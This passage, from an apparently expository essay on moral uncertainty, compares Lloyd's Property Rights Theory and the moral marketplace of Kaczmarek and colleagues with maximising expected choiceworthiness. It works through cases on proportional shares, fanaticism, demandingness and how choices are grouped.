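| **Lowest score** | **1/3** | **2/3** | **1/3** |

Y wins. The result is the same if each representative names her favourite deal, then her two favourites, and so on, until some deal is on every list.

Because Position Maximin uses only rankings, it covers theories that Nash's rule cannot. Cotton-Barratt and Greaves assume that every theory treats gambles as expected utility theory does, and they admit they do not know how to remove it. This assumption excludes theories that give extra weight to a gamble's worst possible result. Lloyd also cites Sergio Tenenbaum, who argues that risk can change what kind of act a person is performing, so a deontologist need not treat a risk of harm as a fraction of the harm. Kaczmarek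 and colleagues consider only theories with a meaningful scale of differences, which they say is for simplicity. Their representatives maximise expected scores when there is a lottery.

Position Maximin also works better when one theory is split into two. In 80/20 Procreation, it gives fertility 56%, the same as the marketplace. If Jane's utilitarianism turns out to be two theories that agree about her options, fertility still gets 56%, because a second representative with the same ranking never changes the lowest score. The joint theory's sensitivity to the number of theories therefore comes from replacing Position Maximin with Nash's rule.

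However, using only rankings ignores how strongly representatives prefer one option to another. In the table, Y would win even if the first representative thought it barely better than Z. The result also depends on how one counts options. If only the first two representatives bargain, and X is replaced with three slightly different versions that they rank in opposite orders, a version of X wins instead of Y. Lloyd avoids this problem for money and time by assuming there is a privileged way to measure them, such as hours rather than hours squared. He adopts Position Maximin only tentatively.

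### Deals about later choices

The Property Rights Theory also lets representatives trade influence over different choices. In a case called Priorities, a person has 50% credence in each of two theories. She has 100 units to spend now on D or E, and will have another 100 to spend later on E or F. If she spends d, e and f in total on D, E and F, the outcome scores 10d + 2e + f on the first theory and d + 2e + 10f on the second.

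Without a deal, the first theory's representative buys 50 units of D now and 50 of E later, while the second's buys 50 of E now and 50 of F later. Each theory scores 750. If the representatives agree to spend everything on D now and everything on F later, each theory scores 1,100. In effect, each representative gives up her say over one choice in return for control of the other.

But the person may change her mind before the second choice. Lloyd thinks she should not be bound by a theory she has largely abandoned. She should imagine that she has always had her present credences and evidence, work out what the representatives would have agreed about all her choices so far, and follow the part of the deal that covers her present choice. Suppose that in Priorities her credence in the second theory falls to 20% after she has bought D. I calculate that under Lloyd's rule she should now spend about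 66 units on F instead of 100.

This rule causes problems for deals that work like insurance. In Lloyd's case Risk, there is a 20% chance that the person will receive a second budget, and one theory has much more to lose than the other from how the person might spend it. That theory's representative gives up her share of the first budget in exchange for 75% of the second being spent as she prefers. The deal raises her expected score from 0 to 35.7. But if the money arrives, the person must act as if she had known all along that it would. The representative would then have got a worse deal, so only 55% is spent her way. This makes her expected score about −33, which is worse than with no deal. Lloyd thinks it would be wrong for a theory to benefit from the person's earlier ignorance, but the rule leads representatives to accept contracts that the person will not honour.

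Lloyd's theory can also explain why it might be worth giving something up to learn which moral theory is true. Suppose a person has 50% credence in each of two theories and 100 units of money to spend. Each theory's best use of the money scores 10 per unit on that theory and −10 on the other, while a compromise scores 9 per unit on both. Without more information, the representatives agree on the compromise and each score 900. Consulting an infallible oracle would reveal the true theory but lower the score by w on either theory's scale. Since each representative is certain that her own theory is true, each expects to get the whole budget and score 1,000 − w. Both therefore want to consult the oracle if w is less than 100. MEC recommends the same limit if the two scales are comparable.

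This result depends on the representatives being certain of the oracle's answer. If they thought both answers equally likely, as the person does, each would expect an equal chance of 1,000 and −1,000. Both would then prefer the compromise and refuse to consult the oracle, even for free.

Kaczmarek and colleagues keep Lloyd's endowments, contracts and lottery, and they add the option of doing whatever the lottery would most probably select. They omit his rule for changed credences and his account of moral information. They also have no separate method for trades between present and future choices, so in Priorities the marketplace reaches the score of 1,100 only if the person treats both purchases as a single plan. If she considers each purchase separately, neither representative has anything to offer the other, and both theories stay at 750.

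## Disputes over shares, stakes, demandingness and the grouping of choices

### Why proportional shares?

The marketplace and Lloyd's Property Rights Theory both start by giving each moral theory a share proportional to our credence in it. AidanGoth, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected to this starting point in Plant's essay, arguing that proportional shares, if they are right, should follow from a theory of moral uncertainty rather than be assumed by it (*All of AidanGoth's Comments + Replies*). In Cotton-Barratt and Greaves' model, credence sets bargaining power instead, and a proportional split follows only in some cases.

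Plant told AidanGoth that it seems natural to give 80% of your resources to a theory in which you have 80% credence, and less natural to give it 80% of the "bargaining power". He accepted that the best form of the view was an open question.

Kaczmarek and colleagues rely on the same intuition and also appeal to fair ownership. The fact that a market needs owners does not explain why credence should fix the size of each share. Fair shares matter among people because people have claims on one another, but it is hard to see what claim a false moral theory has on anyone's money.

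Plant could have given a better answer. Suppose that a theory's share should depend only on its credence, and that splitting a theory into two near-identical versions should not change their combined share. Only proportional shares meet both conditions. If shares followed the square of credence, for example, a 60/40 division of belief would produce a 69/31 division of money. Splitting the 60% theory into two 30% versions would cut their combined share to 53%. But this argument equally supports using credences as the exponents in Cotton-Barratt and Greaves' model. A supporter of MEC would also reject the first condition, because she thinks influence should depend on the stakes too.

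That leaves the intuition about Torn Up, and Lloyd considers whether it is merely a bias. Investors offered four bond funds and one stock fund often put four-fifths of their savings into bonds, while those offered one bond fund and four stock funds often put four-fifths into stocks. In some experiments, people also divide their resources in proportion to the probabilities of ordinary events, which can be a mistake. Suppose a ball has a 60% chance of being red and a 40% chance of being blue, and every dollar bet on the right colour returns two. Betting $100 on red returns $120 on average, while a 60/40 split returns $104. Lloyd replies that his intuition about moral uncertainty survives reflection much better than any similar intuition about factual uncertainty. That is some evidence against a bias, though it rests on one philosopher's report of his own intuitions.

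Cotton-Barratt and Greaves doubt that bargaining captures the intuition in favour of splitting. In their example, James is torn between a poverty charity and an animal charity, and each theory's score rises linearly with the money given. Under their bargaining rule, a weighted coin toss for the whole budget scores as well as a split. The same is true in Torn Up, where a 60% chance of giving everything to deworming has expected scores of 340 and 260, the same as the 60/40 split. Neither representative in the marketplace would object to the toss, so Jane should split her money only because the split is the default.

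Cotton-Barratt and Greaves do not think that people who want to split a gift would be equally happy to toss for it. They conclude that either the scores in such cases are not really linear, so that MEC could recommend splitting too, or the wish to split is a mistake. One defence of the toss is that if thousands of donors tossed, their combined gifts would be close to a proportional split. Cotton-Barratt and Greaves reply that we should settle what one uncertain person ought to do before asking which rule would coordinate a crowd. Lloyd is not sure he shares their intuition about the toss. The objection does not directly favour MEC, which also ranks the toss and the split equally, since both have an expected choiceworthiness of 308 in Torn Up. It does suggest that part of the appeal of splitting comes from something other than fair shares, perhaps a dislike of gambling with the whole gift.

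A donor might also split her money to be sure that she herself does some good. Greaves, Thomas and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the desire to make a difference* that this kind of motive can conflict with benevolence. Someone averse to risk about the difference she makes may reject an option that gives the world at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some. If many people choose this way, they can together make the world worse. This is a reason to ask which motive lies behind the intuition, though it does not refute the appeal to fair shares.

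### High stakes and small credences

Kaczmarek and colleagues say that one advantage of the marketplace is that it resists "fanaticism". A decision rule is fanatical if a tiny chance of a large enough benefit can outweigh a modest but certain one. In their case Lives or Souls, you are confident that you should give to the Against Malaria Foundation, but have a very small credence in a religion according to which the Against Hell Foundation saves souls from eternal damnation.

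Suppose you have $10,000 and 0.1% credence in the religion, and a given sum would save either one life or one soul. The marketplace gives the religious charity $10 and the malaria charity $9,990. Under MEC, the religious charity gets everything if a soul is worth more than about 1,000 lives on a common scale. Raising the value of a soul a millionfold would make no difference in the marketplace, because the religion's representative would still own $10 and have nothing to trade.

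The result depends on treating your doubt about the religion as moral. Whether hell exists seems to be a factual question, and representatives maximise their expected scores under factual uncertainty. If the representative of an ordinary morality gives hell a 0.1% chance of existing and cares about people who might go there, she too may want to fund the religious charity. The same difficulty arises in an example from Cotton-Barratt and Greaves. Heiyau is almost sure that insects are not sentient, but there are about 10¹⁹ of them, so she devotes nearly all her time and money to insect suffering. Bargaining among moral theories would not restrain her, because her doubt is about what insects can feel.

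In the marketplace, a moral theory with very low credence can also determine how a great deal of money is spent. Kaczmarek and colleagues think bargaining is unlikely to favour an option that only a low-credence theory values, but their rule can favour one when that theory's representative can do enough damage. Suppose a donor has $10,000 and 99% credence in a theory that favours vaccines. The other 1% is in a theory whose favourite project, by the first theory's standards, does a hundred times as much harm per dollar as vaccines do good. The second theory's next choice is half as valuable as its favourite by that theory's standards, and does neither good nor harm by the first theory's.

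Without a deal, the second representative spends her $100 on the harmful project and cancels all the good that the other $9,900 does. The first representative would pay almost anything to prevent that. If c is the fraction of the budget that goes to the harmless project under a deal, the gains are 1.01 − c for the first side and 0.5c − 0.01 for the second. Their product peaks at c = 0.515, so $5,150 goes to a project that has value only under a theory with 1% credence. If each side's gain were raised to the power of its credence, with the same disagreement point, the figure would be about $299. The marketplace needs those exponents to support the claim that it avoids fanaticism.

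The marketplace ignores the size of the stakes, which limits the Against Hell Foundation to $10 but can also be a drawback. Cotton-Barratt and Greaves describe a person with 60% credence that eating meat is fine and 40% credence that it is on a par with cannibalism. If it is fine, she only very slightly prefers meat to vegetarian food. They think it might well be appropriate for her to abstain. Under MEC she should abstain if the second theory's stakes are more than one and a half times the first's. But in the marketplace, if she considers the meal alone, the two representatives have nothing to trade, and the lottery gives meat a 60% chance. The likeliest-option rule therefore permits only eating meat, however wrong it is on the second theory.

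Plant suggests that the representative who slightly prefers meat could agree to a salad in return for something she cares about more, such as extra charity work later. This bargain seems sensible, but it requires the person to consider the meal together with other choices.

Lloyd raises a more general form of the problem against his own theory. Suppose a person moves her credence from one moral theory to a "hundredfold amplification" of it, which ranks everything the same way but makes every difference in choiceworthiness a hundred times as large. This could change what she should do in many cases under MEC, but it changes nothing under Lloyd's theory or the marketplace. Lloyd replies that intertheoretic comparisons are impossible, so there is no such thing as an amplified theory.

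MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord think we make such comparisons all the time. They say, for instance, that killing animals is much worse if animals have the same rights as humans than if they do not. Lloyd agrees, but he takes this to mean that killing an animal is worse relative to some benchmark within each theory, such as killing a human. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord also compare two forms of utilitarianism that differ only over whether animals count, and it seems obvious to them that saving a human life matters equally on both. Lloyd points out that the theories differ on whether one may harm a human to help animals, and he thinks one could equally say that the humans-only theory gives more weight to human life.

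Lloyd's main argument concerns total and average utilitarianism. Suppose the world's population could grow from 6 billion to 24 billion if average happiness halved. If a unit of total happiness counts the same as a unit of average happiness, the stakes are 12 billion times as high on the total view as on the average view, which he finds implausible. One could choose an exchange rate that makes the stakes equal here. But if the population could instead grow from 6 to 7 billion if average happiness fell by 0.1%, the same rate would make the stakes about 83 times as high on the total view. Lloyd concludes that no rate is plausible in every case.

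That inference seems hasty, because theories that value different things should disagree about which choices matter most, so we should not expect their stakes to match everywhere. The example better supports the weaker claim that we have no basis for choosing a rate. Lloyd himself says he has no knockdown argument. If comparisons are sometimes possible, a rule that never uses them ignores relevant information in those cases.

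### When one representative is indifferent

MEC can also make morality very demanding. In the case Kaczmarek and colleagues call Nets or Wheels, George has saved a few thousand dollars for his dream car when the Against Malaria Foundation asks him for money to save a child's life. He mostly believes a commonsense theory on which donating is admirable but optional, but he has some credence in Singer's view that keeping the money would be seriously wrong. Donating is permissible on both theories, so MEC seems to require George to donate everything even if his credence in Singer's view is small.

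Suppose George has $4,000 and 10% credence in Singer's view. Singer's representative donates her $400. The commonsense representative has $3,600 and does not mind whether it goes to charity or towards a car. Kaczmarek and colleagues stipulate that either use is appropriate, so George may donate all $4,000, or donate $400 and put the rest towards the car. They like this result because people who find a demanding morality more credible have to give more.

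However, the stipulation conflicts with Pareto optimality, a condition they adopt from Nash, and they do not discuss the conflict. Donating everything is better for Singer's representative than donating $400 and no worse for the commonsense one, so it is a Pareto improvement, and the condition rules out buying the car. The Nash product does not rank the options, because the commonsense representative gains nothing from any of them and every product is therefore zero. To prove that his rule is the only one satisfying his conditions, Nash assumes that some outcome would make every bargainer strictly better off, and here no outcome does.

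Kaczmarek and colleagues could reply that Pareto optimality applies only to contracts, and that a representative signs a contract only if she gains from it. The commonsense representative would then be free to spend her own share on anything her theory permits. This keeps George's choice open, but it is awkward in other cases. Lloyd describes someone who thinks animal suffering probably doesn't matter and is choosing between tofu and foie gras. If it does matter, he must eat the tofu, and if not, he may eat either. Lloyd finds it plausible that eating the foie gras would be inappropriate. But the diner's main theory is indifferent between the two dishes, just as George's is between the charity and the car, so the same reply would allow the foie gras. Lloyd's rule for dividing gains selects only from Pareto optimal deals, so it would recommend the tofu, but it would also recommend that George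 donate everything.

A personal reason for George to want the car might distinguish the cases, but if that makes the commonsense representative prefer the car, she will insist on spending her share on it. George would then act inappropriately by giving everything away. Kaczmarek and colleagues cite a similar objection by Leora Sung, that if defenders of MEC appeal to self-interest, people would no longer be free to make sacrifices. The marketplace therefore needs an account of optional acts, which a ranking from better to worse does not provide.

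### One choice or two

Cotton-Barratt and Greaves' main objection to bargaining is that its verdicts can depend on how a person groups her choices. In their case Two Binary Choices, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die. She must also give $1 million either to reducing the risk of human extinction or to supporting homeless people. She has 50% credence in total utilitarianism and 50% in a commonsense theory. Cotton-Barratt and Greaves give these scores, with the utilitarian score first:

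| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| **Reduce extinction risk** | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| **Support homeless people** | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

The utilitarian representative cares far more about where the money goes than about the killing, and the commonsense representative has the opposite priority. If Jenny takes the choices separately, neither has anything to trade, and a fair coin decides each one. All four combinations are equally likely, so each theory has an expected score of (10 + 9 − 9 − 10)/4 = 0. If she takes the choices together, the representatives agree to let the two die and reduce extinction risk, and each scores 9.

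The likeliest-option rule does not help when Jenny takes the choices separately. Each choice is a tie, so she may choose any of the four combinations, including the one that scores −9 on both theories. If her credence in utilitarianism rose to 51%, the rule would require her to kill one person and reduce extinction risk, which scores −10 on the commonsense theory.

MEC avoids the problem here because the scores from the two choices add up. If the scales are comparable, letting the two die is better by 9 points in expectation whatever Jenny does with the money, and reducing extinction risk is better by 9 whatever she does about the killing. Kaczmarek and colleagues point out that a version of MEC that normalises the scores of theories without a common scale also has a small-worlds problem.

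Plant thinks the objection shows only that planning a life is complicated, as it is even for someone with no moral doubts. But Cotton-Barratt and Greaves accept that people must simplify. They object that a reasonable simplification of the problem can produce a very different answer.

Kaczmarek and colleagues reply with a principle they call decisionism, inspired by the philosopher Brian Hedden. On this view, a person's options are the plans she can decide on now. Nobody can decide on a complete plan for the rest of her life, unless perhaps she is about to die, but almost anyone can decide on one of Jenny's four combinations. So Jenny should consider both choices together, let the two die and reduce extinction risk. They think this is the right result and are "cautiously optimistic" about the principle.

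Decisionism makes the grouping less arbitrary, but it ties moral permission to planning ability. Someone with Jenny's beliefs and choices might panic and be able to think only about whether to kill. The choice is then a tie for her, so she is permitted to kill the one person, while the calmer Jenny is not. Appropriate action depends partly on a person's limits, since nobody can act on facts she does not know. But the panicking person is able to let the two die, so it is unclear why her difficulty with planning should give her permission to kill.

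Better planning can also lead to a worse verdict. Suppose Jenny can plan for a third choice, whether to take part in an atrocity that would do slightly more good than harm. Taking part scores 2 on utilitarianism and −200 on the commonsense theory, and refusing scores −2 and 200. A lottery between the two representatives' favourite plans still gives each an expected score of 0. In any good deal, Jenny refuses to take part and reduces extinction risk. If she also lets the two die, the scores are 7 and 209, with a Nash product of 1,463. If she kills the one, they are 8 and 190, with a product of 1,520. So the deal now requires the killing, whereas Jenny would have to let the two die if she could plan for only two choices. The commonsense representative gains so much from the third choice that she has to give up the first under the Nash rule.

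Lloyd's lifelong contracts cover all the choices a person has faced, so the result does not depend on whether she could have planned them together. Suppose Jenny learns about the $1 million only after she has made the choice about killing. If she considers the money alone, the options tie. Under Lloyd's theory, she should ask what the representatives would have agreed if she had always known about both choices, and so give the money to reducing extinction risk. She should do this even if she has already killed the one person, which would leave the commonsense theory with a score of −10.

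No one could carry out Lloyd's full calculation. He answers that MEC also becomes complicated when it has to cover theories without a common scale, and that a standard for judging acts need not be a method for choosing them. People could use a simpler method that roughly matches the standard, but he leaves that method to future work. Until someone supplies it, the problem of small worlds remains, because Cotton-Barratt and Greaves asked for a simplification that gives nearly the same answers.

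Cotton-Barratt and Greaves have come to view bargaining more favourably. In 2019, they tentatively judged it inferior to at least one version of MEC, because of how it treats gambles and because of the problem of small worlds. They thought the most plausible reason to disagree was that bargaining is more resistant to fanaticism. In the 2024 journal version, which Kaczmarek and colleagues quote, they conclude that bargaining is neither obviously superior to MEC nor clearly inferior. They still regard the choice between smaller and larger groupings as arbitrary.
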